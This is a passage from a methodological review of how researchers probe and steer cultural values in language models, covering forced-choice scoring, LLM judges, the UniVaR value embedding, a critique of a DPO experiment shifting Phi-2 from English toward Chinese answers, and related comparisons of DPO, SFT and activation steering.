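A forced choice replaces the abstract question with a decision. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* turns a survey question about the importance of religion into a dilemma about a company that plans to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The model has to support the policy (A) or oppose it (B). The researchers don't wait for a written answer. They read the scores that the model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B" just before it would choose one, and calculate

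P = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)]

where z₁ is the score of the secular option and z₂ that of the traditional one. This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers randomise which option is A and average P over many scenarios.

This method needs only one pass through the model per scenario and can detect small shifts. If training raises P from 0.55 to 0.70, the model's most probable answer stays the same, so recording only that answer would miss the change. The method also produces a value for P when the model would have refused to answer, which can be a weakness. If a model gives A a probability of 2%, B 1% and all other tokens, including the start of a refusal, 97%, P is still 0.67, although the model would almost never choose either option. Reporting the combined probability of A and B would reveal this.

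Researchers can measure a model's values from its token scores, but many commercial services do not provide these scores. The answer the scores favour may also differ from the one the model would write. Libovický cites research by Wang and colleagues in which the first-token probabilities of models trained to follow instructions did not match their text answers.

A scenario may also measure a different value from the survey question it replaces. To check this, the researchers asked 65 Vietnamese people ten survey questions and gave them three matching scenarios for each. Answers to six of the ten questions correlated significantly with people's choices in the scenarios. The correlation was strong for the importance of God (0.65) and respect for authority (0.58). The researchers count trust in other people among the six, but its correlation was −0.30, so those scenarios may not measure trust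 as intended. The correlation for national pride was not significant, probably because its scenarios were about nationalism versus cosmopolitanism instead of pride.

The three models in this study also looked more secular and more self-expressive in the scenarios than in direct survey questions. A researcher who used direct questions before training and scenarios afterwards could mistake this difference for an effect of the training.

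Didenko and colleagues' test, GYROval, records which option a model chooses, so it also works with commercial models. It has 224 scenarios, one for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of values. The score is the share of choices that favour secular over sacred values, or emancipative values such as autonomy and equality over obedience. The researchers tested 20 models in English and 11 of them in Russian as well.

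The scores depended heavily on the model's role. Averaged over all models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.80 when a model judged someone else's behaviour, but 0.57 when it acted as an agent for a user. One model, A-vibe, had scores on the sacred–secular scale that differed by 0.50 between roles. A model steered with advice questions could therefore show a clear shift when giving advice and a much smaller one when carrying out tasks, and a test with only one role would miss the difference.

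Rankings were more stable than scores. The models' rankings in English and Russian correlated at 0.90 on the emancipative scale and 0.79 on the secular scale, and the same models tended to rank at the top and bottom across roles. Ranks in the middle varied more, with T-Lite ranging from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scale depending on the role. It is therefore safer to say that a trained model is more traditional than its starting model on the same items than to say that it is 60% traditional.

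GYROval also shows that repeated answers can make a result look more certain than it is. The researchers ran every English scenario at least 30 times, at a setting where models nearly always repeat themselves, so a model's thousands of answers typically contained about as much information as 227 independent ones. When the researchers counted every answer separately, 11 of 22 comparisons between English and Russian were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but none were when they counted each scenario once. Repeated sampling helps estimate the spread of a model's answers, but researchers need more questions to show that a shift extends beyond the ones they tested.

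GYROval's main weakness is the fixed order of its options. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. The second option was also slightly longer on average. A model that tends to pick the second or longer option would therefore seem more secular and emancipative than it is. The researchers kept the order fixed because a pilot had found no substantial order effect, but they did not record the pilot's size.

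A model may choose between two options for reasons unrelated to its values. This is a particular risk after DPO, which can teach a model to prefer longer or shorter text. Asking every question twice, with the options swapped, corrects for a preference for one position. A model that always picks the second option then scores 0.5, and the bias is easy to spot because the model reverses its decision on every item.

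### Free answers scored by a judge

Judging free answers comes closest to ordinary use, because people who ask a model for advice usually get several paragraphs. A judge can identify whether a reply tells someone to work late, suggests a compromise or avoids the question. The judge is usually another language model, since people cannot read tens of thousands of replies. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify stances, and Jeripity Venkata used two models to rate advice on a scale from collectivist to individualist.

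How well a language model works as a judge depends on what it has to decide. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. Language models then labelled the main character's gender, picked out cultural details and rated each detail's relevance to each of three cultural contexts on a scale of 1 to 7. The gender labels matched people's in 91% of the English texts, 83% of the French and 82% of the Chinese.

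On cultural relevance, the model's ratings differed from people's by 2.09 points on average. The weighted kappa between the model's and people's ratings, a score of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28, though the rank correlation was a moderate 0.56. People did not agree especially well with each other either. Judging whether an answer puts duty before leisure is probably easier than judging cultural relevance and harder than judging a character's gender. A judge will therefore be more reliable if it answers a specific question, such as whether the reply recommends overtime, than if it rates how Chinese the reply is.

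A judge could also recognise the language or country behind a text without considering its values. The ratings in *Beyond Surface Cues* may reflect this problem. In every language and both kinds of text, the details were rated on average as most relevant to the culture associated with the text's language, by 2.4 to 4.8 points. That could mean that models write in culturally specific ways, or only that a text written in Chinese mentions more Chinese names.

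Feng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the source language of each detail, to test how much surface cues such as names and wording reveal it. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on the original text. Translation into English reduced its accuracy to 72.1%, and replacing names with a neutral token reduced it to 55.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Names and wording therefore explain much of the classifier's accuracy, but not all of it. The remaining accuracy above chance could come from cultural differences or subtler traces of the source language. The researchers removed these cues from the text given to the classifier but not from the text given to the judge, so the experiment does not show how much the judge's ratings depended on them.

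If a steered model mentions Shanghai more often, a judge may rate its advice as more Chinese even when the advice has not changed. Replacing names and places before scoring reduces this risk, but removing the obvious words is not always enough. When Feng and colleagues deleted names and gendered terms from English stories, a classifier's score for identifying the main character's gender fell from 0.999 to 0.634, where 0.5 is chance. In French stories the score fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, because French grammar also marks gender on many other words.

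A native speaker also can't rule out hidden traces by reading a sample. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) examined text that models had written directly in German and Spanish. A classifier flagged 60% of Gemini's German texts as translated, but a native speaker flagged none in a small sample. The same person flagged 37.5% for Llama. The classifier may have made mistakes, but it may also have detected patterns that people overlook, which an automated judge might detect too.

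The judge should also not be told which answers came from the trained model, because its scores may then be biased toward the shift the researchers expect. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores on a random sample of answers shows how much to trust it. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the chance that it shares the tested model's assumptions.

### Distance in a value embedding

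A text embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Ordinary embeddings place texts on similar subjects close together, so a reply that recommends overtime may be next to one that advises against it. Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained UniVaR to place answers by the values they express instead. Researchers can use such an embedding to measure whether a model's answers move from the English region toward the Chinese one, as the team did for a small model called Phi-2.

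The researchers trained UniVaR on the roughly one million question-and-answer pairs described in the previous section, which cover 87 values in 25 languages. They used answers from eight language models for training and kept seven other models for testing. Translating everything into English removes the most obvious clue, the language of the text.

The training itself has no labels for values. It uses a contrastive method, which teaches an embedding to place matching items close together and other items further apart. Here, a match is two sets of question-and-answer pairs from the same model in the same language, such as two sets of ChatGLM's Chinese answers. Answers from one model in two languages do not count as a match, because the researchers assume that a model expresses different values in each language. For each set, the loss is

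loss = −log [exp(s(a, a′)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, b)/τ)]

where a and a′ are the embeddings of the matching sets, s measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar sets. The sum runs over a′ and the non-matching sets in the same training batch. With a batch of 64, the loss is log 64, or 4.16, if all sets are equally similar to a. It approaches 0 as a′ becomes much more similar to a than any other set is.

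Using sets of answers helps because one answer gives little information about a model's values. Using sets also makes the subject of any single question less useful as a clue. The researchers tried maximum set sizes of 1, 5, 20 and 80, and chose 5 because it gave the best overall results.

The researchers tested UniVaR on answers to questions based on the World Values Survey, Schwartz's questionnaire, the GLOBE survey and ValuePrism, a large collection of situations that involve values. They tried to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced each answer by looking at the 50 nearest labelled answers in the embedding (k-nearest neighbours, or k-NN). This identified the right combination 20.37% of the time, compared with 4.03% for LaBSE, the best ordinary embedding, and 0.78% for guessing.

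UniVaR's advantage was smaller when the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings, with UniVaR scoring 18.67% and LaBSE 11.76%. Ordinary embeddings therefore contain much of the same information, but it has less effect on the distances between answers. The first comparison is more relevant because researchers use distance to measure a shift.

A control tested whether UniVaR recognises models by features unrelated to values. On ordinary requests, such as writing a search algorithm in Python, its accuracy fell to 2.55%, while LaBSE's rose to 6.58%. This is good evidence that UniVaR does not pick up every feature of a model's style. But UniVaR learned only from value-eliciting questions, so it could still recognise models by habits that are common in advice and rare in Python code, such as opening with a disclaimer or listing both sides.

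The European Parliament test gives only limited evidence that UniVaR ignores translationese. On single sentences, UniVaR identified the original language only 8.4% of the time, less than any ordinary embedding. The 17% mentioned in the previous section came from a question-and-answer format, which is closer to how UniVaR is used. Most ordinary embeddings still scored higher in that format, but GloVe, a simple word-based one, scored lower, at 13.8%. The test also covered only European languages, so it doesn't show how well UniVaR ignores traces of translation from Chinese.

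The larger problem is that UniVaR learns to distinguish combinations of model and language rather than to identify values. If two models give the same advice in English, the loss still rewards UniVaR for separating them, which it can do only by using other differences. These could include length, politeness and how often each model refuses. Distances in UniVaR also do not correspond to known differences on a survey scale, and one cannot tell from a move toward the Chinese region which values have changed.

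Cahyawijaya and colleagues offer evidence that the space reflects values. Answers in the same language from different models tend to cluster together, although training never treated them as matches. Arabic answers are close to Indonesian and Malay ones, even though Arabic is unrelated to those languages. The researchers attribute this to shared Islamic values. Chinese, Japanese and Korean answers also form a group, which they attribute to shared Confucian and Buddhist values.

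Translation quality might also explain the East Asian group. The translation program was about as weak in Japanese and Korean as in Chinese, and similar errors could have pushed the English versions closer together. This would not explain the position of Arabic, which the program translated much better.

DPO makes the problem worse because it can teach a model the same features that UniVaR may rely on. If the chosen answers are translations from Chinese, the trained model may write more like translated Chinese, and UniVaR may place it closer to the Chinese region for that reason alone. The translation-only training run described in the previous section would show how large this effect is.

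A similar control worked in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), which compared debates in Chinese and English using ordinary embeddings. The researchers translated the Chinese debates into English, and the English ones into Chinese and back, so that both had been machine-translated. Most of the original difference disappeared, but a smaller one remained with all three embeddings. Skipping this step would have greatly overstated how much the content differed.

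### What a sound measurement needs

The test should cover subjects and sources that the model did not see in training, because a model can learn to recommend overtime without giving more weight to duty in other situations. The test also needs enough questions to detect small shifts. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that reliably detecting a shift of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 1,000 questions, more than four times as many as GYROval has.

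Each question should appear in several wordings, with the options in both orders and some statements reversed. The untrained model's answers to these versions show how much variation comes from wording alone, and a shift no larger than that is weak evidence that the model's values have moved. The versions should include the original survey wording, since that is the one people answered. Nguyen and Ahmad found that returning to the original wording reduced the noise-to-signal ratio of their least stable item from 1.45 to 0.95.

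A model trained to answer English prompts the way it answers Chinese ones should also be tested in Chinese and in a third language, such as French. If only the English answers change, French speakers would still get the old advice. If the Chinese answers also become more collectivist, the model may have gone past its target, which was defined by its original Chinese answers.

A model has moved toward the values of people in China only if its answers have come closer to theirs, and not just to another model's Chinese answers. The comparison should also include other countries, because a model whose answers have become more moderate or more random may come closer to China, Brazil and Norway by similar amounts, in which case there would be no reason to call the change Chinese.

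## An experiment in full: moving Phi-2 from English to Chinese answers

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tried the whole procedure on one small model, Phi-2, and describe it in only two pages, in Appendix G of the UniVaR paper. They used DPO to make Phi-2 favour answers that other models had given in Chinese over answers given in English, then measured the change with UniVaR. They present the experiment as a demonstration of what the embedding can do.

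Microsoft released Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, in December 2023 without any preference training. It learned mainly from English text, and UniVaR places its answers near those that other models give in English. Chinese was an ambitious target because, in the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared the average positions of answers in seven languages and found English and Chinese the furthest apart of all 21 pairs.

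### The training data and settings

The questions came from ValuePrism, which contains about 31,000 situations written by people. ChatGLM 6B and SeaLLM 7B, not Phi-2, wrote the answers. In each pair, the Chinese answer was the chosen one and the English answer was the rejected one. ChatGLM and SeaLLM can both answer in either language, so knowing which model wrote an answer would not necessarily reveal whether it was the chosen one.

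One sentence in the appendix reverses the direction. It describes the aim as steering "from Chinese language values to English", but then gives the Chinese answers as the preferred ones. The rest of the appendix, including its figure's title and caption, describes a move from English to Chinese, and the results fit that direction.

The researchers trained on 80% of the data and kept the rest for testing. They set β to 0.01 and the learning rate to 0.0000001, each a tenth of the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The smaller β lets Phi-2 move further from its starting point, but the low learning rate makes every step small. With an optimiser such as Adam, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, most weights could change by no more than about 0.0001 in 1,000 steps.

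The researchers trained Phi-2 for 3,000 steps but do not report the number of pairs, either in total or per step. With one pair per situation, the training set would contain about 24,800 pairs. At 8 pairs per step, 3,000 steps would be roughly one pass through the data. At 64 pairs per step, it would be nearly eight passes, which would give Phi-2 more opportunity to learn the wording of particular answers.

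They also do not say whether they translated the Chinese answers into English before training. They probably did, since they translated the paper's other Chinese answers, and all the sample answers they print from Phi-2 are in English. If they did not, Phi-2 may have learned to reply in Chinese, in which case the printed answers would be translations. Either way, traces of translation could have affected the final measurements.

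### How far Phi-2 moved

To measure the shift, the researchers averaged the positions of Phi-2's answers in UniVaR and calculated the straight-line distance from that average to the average for English answers and to the average for Chinese answers. The appendix figure labels these distances "value similarity", but a smaller number means the answers are more alike.

| Training steps | Distance from the English centre | Distance from the Chinese centre |
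|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 9.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.79 | 9.46 |
| 3,000 | 8.29 | 5.00 |

By the end, Phi-2's distance from the Chinese centre had fallen by 49%, and it was closer to that centre than to the English one. But it was still further from the Chinese centre than it had originally been from the English one, so its answers were less typical of Chinese answers than they had been of English ones.

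The distance from the Chinese centre fell by only 0.26 in the first 1,000 steps, about 6% of the total drop, and by another 4.46 in the next 2,000. The researchers did not repeat the run or report how much the distances vary by chance, so the initial drop might be noise.

Training can steadily raise the odds of an answer and still appear to start slowly before a rapid change. Suppose that Phi-2 initially gives the target answer to a question 1% of the time, and that every 1,000 steps multiply the odds of that answer by about 7.4. It would then give the target answer 7% of the time after 1,000 steps, 36% after 2,000 and 80% after 3,000. A developer who stopped after 1,000 steps could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

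Two distances also cannot fully describe a position in a space with many dimensions. In the first 1,000 steps, Phi-2 could have moved a long way without getting much closer to either centre, for instance by starting to write longer answers.

These distances are meaningful only within this experiment. Those in the table imply that the English and Chinese centres are at least 6.22 apart, but in the April 2024 version of the paper, which used an earlier UniVaR, they were only 0.70 apart on ValuePrism questions. The researchers do not report how far an ordinary Chinese model's answers are from the Chinese centre, so readers cannot judge whether a distance of 5.00 is small.

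### Phi-2's answers at each stage

The researchers also print Phi-2's answers to three questions, shortened in places. The table summarises the answers to two of these questions. One is about tradition and comes from Schwartz's questionnaire. The other asks whether to laugh at a friend's joke that isn't very funny or be honest and not force a reaction.

| Training steps | How important is it to honour your culture's traditions? | Should I laugh at my friend's joke? |
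|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wants to, but also wants to explore the world and learn from other people | It is better to be honest and not force a reaction |
| 1,000 | Values them highly, because they give identity, a link to ancestors and well-being | Laughing is supportive and honesty is respectful, so balance the two |
| 2,000 | Very important, because they are the source of identity and heritage | Laugh if you like the joke, and otherwise say that it isn't funny |
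| 3,000 | "The traditional culture must be respected and learned" | "do not laugh out loud, but laugh in the best way" |

The answers about tradition move clearly in the intended direction. At first, Phi-2 sets tradition against curiosity about the world, but after 1,000 steps it no longer mentions curiosity. Its answer to the third question, about how important it is that friends and family can rely on you completely, changes similarly, from "Not very important" to very important in the first 1,000 steps.

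The answers about the joke are harder to interpret. Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe them as a move from affective autonomy, the freedom to follow one's own feelings, to harmony and conformity. The answer after 1,000 steps fits this description because it gives some weight to supporting the friend. But after 2,000 steps Phi-2 recommends telling the friend that the joke isn't funny, which is close to its original advice. The final answer recommends laughing in some way but is too confused to follow.

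The questions about tradition and reliability both begin with "How important is it for you", so a model that had learned to call everything important would give the same answers. The researchers could have checked for this by also asking how important it is to make one's own decisions.

Phi-2's English also got worse. The answers in the table are fluent after 1,000 and 2,000 steps, but after 3,000 steps Phi-2 writes that laughing at jokes "can promote the promotion of friendship" and strengthen "the friendship relationship between friends". It also calls traditional culture "more important" without a comparison.

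Phi-2 may have learned this style from its training data. Such repetitive phrases are common in machine translation, and the chosen answers were probably translated from Chinese. But long DPO training can also damage a model's writing regardless of the data, especially with a small β. A developer could address the first cause with better translations, and the second by stopping training earlier or keeping the model closer to its starting point.

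The timing raises doubts about what UniVaR measured. The sample answers on tradition and reliability had already changed after 1,000 steps, when the distances had hardly moved. The large change in distance came later, in the same period as the clumsy English. This is consistent with UniVaR responding more to the style of the answers than to the advice in them. Three selected answers are too few to establish this, and the average answer may have changed much later than these did. A distance for 2,000 steps would help test this, because the sample answers were still fluent then, but the figure does not include one.

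### Whether UniVaR was a neutral judge

ChatGLM and SeaLLM wrote the answers used to train Phi-2, and they were also two of the eight models whose answers the researchers used to train UniVaR. (Appendix G mentions only "ChatGLM 6B", but the only ChatGLM of that size in the paper's list of models is ChatGLM-3.) UniVaR had therefore already learned to distinguish each model's Chinese answers from its English ones. DPO then trained Phi-2 to favour the same kind of Chinese answer over the same kind of English answer.

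This makes the test partly circular. Suppose ChatGLM's Chinese answers often end with general advice about society, whatever the question. UniVaR could use this pattern to recognise them, and Phi-2 could learn it from the chosen answers. Phi-2's answers would then move toward the Chinese centre without any change in what they recommend. UniVaR and Phi-2 were trained on different questions, so UniVaR could not have memorised the answers in Phi-2's training data, but the pattern would appear in both sets of answers.

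The Chinese centre may have the same problem. The researchers don't report which models' answers they averaged to find it. Nine of the 15 models in the paper can answer in Chinese. If the centre includes ChatGLM and SeaLLM, part of the distance measures how closely Phi-2 resembles the models it learned from. Five of the nine (Yi, LLaMA-2, Llama 3, Command-R and ChatGPT) played no part in training either UniVaR or Phi-2. A centre based only on those five would be a fairer target.

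There is some evidence that more than style changed. UniVaR's low accuracy on ordinary requests suggests that it does not respond to every habit of writing. Phi-2's answers about tradition also changed while its English was still fluent, which imitation of clumsy translations would not explain. Phi-2's expressed values and style probably both changed, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the fall from 9.72 to 5.00.

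### What the researchers did not test

The appendix covers one model, one pair of languages and what appears to be a single training run. Many people in many countries have answered versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, the source of two of the three sample questions, but the researchers did not compare Phi-2's answers with those of people in China. The experiment therefore can't show whether Phi-2 moved toward their values.

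They also did not train a comparison model on pairs without a difference in values, or test whether Phi-2 could still do arithmetic and write code. Phi-2's loss of fluency makes the lack of arithmetic and coding tests more serious, because a model that writes worse may also reason worse.

Other versions of the paper do not fill these gaps. The April 2024 version has no experiment on Phi-2 and describes the transfer of values between models and languages as ongoing work. A version from March 2025 has the same appendix as the conference paper, with the same settings and sample answers. The paper's conference poster does not mention the experiment.

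### Separating values from style

The simplest useful check that requires no more training is to translate the original Phi-2's answers into Chinese and back into English, then measure their distance from the Chinese centre again. Translation should not change the advice in the answers. If the distance still fell from 9.72 to, say, 7.4, translation alone would have produced a shift about half as large as the one in the experiment.

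The researchers could also have a third model rewrite Phi-2's final answers in plain, fluent English without changing the advice. If the rewritten answers moved back toward the English centre, much of the shift was due to style. They would need to rewrite the original Phi-2's answers too, because rewriting might move any text.

Retraining UniVaR without ChatGLM and SeaLLM, or using a different measure, would be a more thorough check. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), for example, introduces another value embedding and a ranking-based measure of how strongly a text expresses a value. In human evaluation, this measure beat rating-based methods in up to 79% of comparisons. If two measures built from different data both showed a shift toward the same values, the shift would be less likely to be a quirk of UniVaR.

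These checks can show whether UniVaR responds to style, but not what caused Phi-2 to change. Finding the cause requires training more copies of the original Phi-2 with the same settings and the same number of pairs, as in the table.

| Training run | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | What a shift toward the Chinese centre would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | English answers translated into Chinese and back | The same answers, untranslated | Traces of translation can cause the shift |
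| Same advice | Chinese answers | English answers that give the same advice | Differences other than the advice can cause it |
| Random labels | Chinese in half the pairs, English in the other half | The other answer in each pair | DPO training can cause it, whichever answers it favours |
| Values only | English answers that put the target values first | English answers by the same model that put the source values first | A change in values can cause it |

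The run on pairs in which both answers give the same advice would be especially informative, because its answers come from the same models and are in the same languages as those in the original experiment. Such pairs should be easy to find, since models often give the same advice in both languages. If this run moved Phi-2 as far as a run on pairs whose advice differs, the difference in advice would have contributed little. But answers with the same advice can still give different reasons, so a small shift in this run would not necessarily be due to style.

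The run with random labels, which don't consistently favour Chinese answers, tests whether the training simply damaged Phi-2. If the model's English still deteriorated and UniVaR still placed it closer to the Chinese centre, UniVaR may be detecting poor English rather than Chinese values.

The values-only run follows the method that Bhatia and colleagues used for political stances. Someone would have to choose the target values in advance. If Phi-2 gave tradition more weight after this run but did not move in the UniVaR embedding, the embedding would be missing the kind of change it is supposed to detect.

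Each run needs to be repeated with several random seeds to show how much the distances vary by chance. If the translation-only and values-only runs each moved Phi-2 by 2 points, together they would not necessarily account for 4 of the 4.72 points in the original experiment, because learning one feature can make it easier or harder to learn the other. The runs would still show whether a change in values alone can move Phi-2, and whether style alone can produce a similar shift.

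## Other experiments, and how DPO compares with other methods

DPO moved Phi-2 closer to Chinese answers, but that experiment covered only one small model and did not compare DPO with other methods. Other researchers have used DPO to change moral preferences, cultural knowledge and answers to factual questions. Some of them also tried SFT, activation steering or prompts on the same task. None repeated the move from English to Chinese advice, so each study provides only partial evidence about this use of DPO.

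### How many pairs a shift takes

A few hundred pairs can be enough to change which of two actions a model favours. In *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12,000 short stories that people had written in English. The researchers had GPT-3.5 translate the stories into French and adapt names and customs to France. Each story gives a social norm, a situation and a person's intention, followed by one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it. In one story, Todd (Tanguy in the French version) is out with friends when his parents call. He can answer and promise to ring back later, or ignore the call and go to a bar.

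These stories make cleaner pairs than answers from two languages do, because both actions follow from the same situation, are in the same language and have similar average lengths. But the pairs don't contrast one culture's values with another's. Four French annotators checked a sample of 500 and found that 98% of the norms fitted French values, so the two versions express much the same morality. The experiment therefore shows how easily DPO can move a moral preference within each language, but it doesn't test how easily DPO can replace one culture's values with another's.

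The researchers trained the base version of Mistral-7B with a β of 0.1, on 8, 84, 840 or 8,400 pairs. They used DPO to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. In some runs they marked the moral action as chosen, and in others the immoral one. They then compared the perplexity of the two endings on 3,500 stories kept out of training. A lower perplexity means the model assigns that ending a higher probability.

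Before training, the moral ending had lower perplexity than the immoral one in 44% of the English stories and 49% of the French ones. Training on 84 pairs visibly changed these shares. With 840 pairs, the model favoured the kind of action it was trained to prefer, whether moral or immoral, in almost every story in both languages.

The model was slightly harder to shift in French than in English. Part of this difference may come from the measure. The untrained model's perplexity averaged 2.4 in French and 3.3 in English, so the same proportional change produces a smaller absolute difference in French. But the share of stories in which the model favoured the trained action also moved slightly less in French, and that measure does not have this problem. A number of pairs that works in one language may therefore work less well in another.

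A near-total shift in perplexity also need not mean a near-total shift in advice. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral assigned the moral ending a higher probability in only 46% of the English stories, but when the researchers described the norm and asked it to choose between the two actions, it picked the moral one 94% of the time in English and 84% in French. They did not repeat this test after DPO, so we don't know whether the training changed the model's advice. The result does show that DPO can change which of two given texts a model assigns a higher probability, with little effect on general knowledge scores.

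### Training on native speakers' judgements

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from native speakers' judgements. Their dataset has 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Nine language models answered the questions, and native speakers scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

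The researchers trained Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and tested them on 150 new questions per culture, in the local language. GPT-4o scored the answers by comparing them with human-approved references, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table gives averages over the four models and three languages.

| Method | Average score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
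| No training | 4.19 |
| Role-play prompt, no training | 4.26 |
| SFT | 3.69 |
| SimPO | 4.44 |
| DPO | 4.57 |
| KTO | 4.62 |

DPO, KTO and SimPO performed similarly, and the best of the three varied by model and language. SFT did worse than DPO in all 12 combinations of model and language, and in seven of them it made the model worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score in Chinese fell from 7.29 to 5.40 with SFT and rose to 7.61 with DPO. However, SFT trained models to imitate the dataset's reference answers, while the other methods trained them on comparisons between model-written answers, so the table reflects a difference in data as well as in method.

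The gains were also uneven. DPO raised Llama's score in Chinese from 3.78 to 4.89, but Mistral's only from 3.53 to 3.61. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. That may be true, but the starting score alone does not predict the gain, since Llama started only slightly ahead of Mistral and gained far more.

CARE mainly tests cultural awareness. Many of its questions ask for facts about particular cultural items, proverbs or slang. Without looking anything up, native Chinese speakers could answer only 50% of the questions about cultural items, and Japanese speakers only 17%. A model can learn what guests usually bring to a dinner in Japan without giving politeness any more weight in its advice.

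The opinion questions come closest to measuring values, and Llama's score on the Chinese ones rose from 4.16 to 5.90. But a higher score means only that an answer is closer to the reference, which could reflect better information or clearer writing rather than a change in values. Some of the improvement also had little to do with culture. DPO on translated general-purpose preference data produced about three quarters of CARE's average gain in Arabic, but only about a sixth in Chinese, where the cultural data did matter.

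### Whether a shift reaches other kinds of question

Some factual questions have more than one right answer. For example, a person with dual citizenship has two nationalities, and a model may tend to name one in English and the other in German. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English prompts as it answers German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. The experiment closely resembles the Phi-2 one, but it targets factual answers instead of values.

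For DPO, the chosen answer was one the model preferred in the target language, and the rejected answer was one it preferred in English. Manev trained a separate adapter for each language with a β of 0.01. Activation steering used the same pairs to calculate a vector. A third method, a persona prompt, told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person who grew up and lives in the target country.

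Manev measured success by repeatedly sampling answers to each question and calculating the Jensen–Shannon distance between the English answers and those in the target language. The distance is 0 if the model gives the same answers equally often in both languages, and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common.

Another test used 50 multiple-choice scenarios for each country, all in English, to check whether the change extended to everyday customs. One scenario is about when dinner starts. The English-centred answer is early evening, and the Spanish one is 9:30 or 10 pm. In another, the choice is between putting empty plastic bottles in the recycling and returning them to a shop for the deposit, as Germans do. The table shows averages over the three languages. The distances come from the version of the pairs that gave the most statistically reliable shifts.

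| Method | Distance from target-language facts | Target-country customs chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.52 | 32.7% |
| DPO | 0.47 | 32.7% |
| Activation steering | 0.46 | 33.3% |
| Persona prompt | 0.43 | 86.0% |

DPO moved the factual answers a little but, on average, did not move the choices about customs. The factual shifts were statistically significant for German and Bulgarian, while the distance for Spanish barely changed, from 0.466 to 0.462. The tests were small, with about 25 people or places per language.

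The transfer worked better in the other direction. Manev also trained adapters on the scenarios about customs, and these adapters moved the factual answers closer to the target language in all nine comparisons, significantly in two. Training on scenarios about dinner, shopping and etiquette may give the model a more general preference for one country's perspective than training on a list of citizenships and occupations. Manev did not test these adapters on new scenarios about customs, so it is unclear how much they changed the model's other choices.

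The limited transfer is the finding from this study most likely to hold for values too. It suggests that training questions about values need to cover many areas of life, such as work, marriage and ageing parents.

The prompt's success is harder to apply to values, because choosing a late dinner in Spain requires knowledge of Spanish habits rather than a view about what matters in life. Manev asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write scenarios with typical and occasionally stereotypical examples, so a model that knows the stereotypes can score well once the prompt names the country. The 86% does suggest that the model already had the relevant knowledge and that the English question did not bring it out.

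DPO's one clear advantage over activation steering was its smaller effect on ordinary facts that needed no correction. On these facts, it changed the Jensen–Shannon distance by 0.002 on average, compared with 0.003 for the prompt and 0.018 for steering. In one setting, the Spanish steering vector made the answers worse for 234 subjects and better for only 58.

### SFT, DPO and activation steering on the same values

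CARE favours DPO over SFT, but a study that targeted values directly found the opposite. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of weakening one of Schwartz's ten values in a model. It applied each method to Falcon3 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, starting from the same 594 statements. A statement about achievement, for example, describes someone eager to set high standards and work hard to meet them.

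For SFT, the researchers turned the statements into survey questions with a scale from 1 to 6. They trained the model to give the lowest rating to every statement about the target value and to keep its original ratings for statements about the other nine values. For DPO, a language model wrote an opposite for each statement. The researchers used the opposite as the chosen answer for the target value and the original statement for the other values. For activation steering, they averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the opposites and the originals.

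SFT worked well on new survey statements, lowering the target value's rating by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives security high priority should side with the poster, and one that gives it lower priority should be more likely to side with the friend.

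For each post, GPT-4o labelled the value at stake and the verdict that someone who cared less about that value would give. The researchers then measured how far each method moved the model's probabilities toward that verdict. Moving 9 percentage points of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one gives a score of 18. The table shows averages over 2,838 posts and seven values. Activation steering has two figures because the researchers tried adding the vector at two places in the model.

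| Model | SFT | DPO | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | +5.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 / −0.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | +10.6 | −3.6 | +0.7 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | +18.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 / −0.4 |

Only SFT consistently moved the verdicts in the intended direction. DPO had little effect on two models and moved LLaMA the wrong way. The average shifts from activation steering were small because larger shifts on individual values cancelled out. In LLaMA, one version of the vector shifted self-direction by +7.3 and achievement by −15.8.

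This is evidence against DPO as Nie and colleagues used it, but not against DPO in general. Bhatia and colleagues achieved large shifts in either direction with pairs of full answers that took opposite sides. Nie and colleagues instead used pairs of short statements about what a person finds important, which look much less like a verdict on a quarrel. They also picked which version of each trained model to test by the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, which is an unreliable sign of success.

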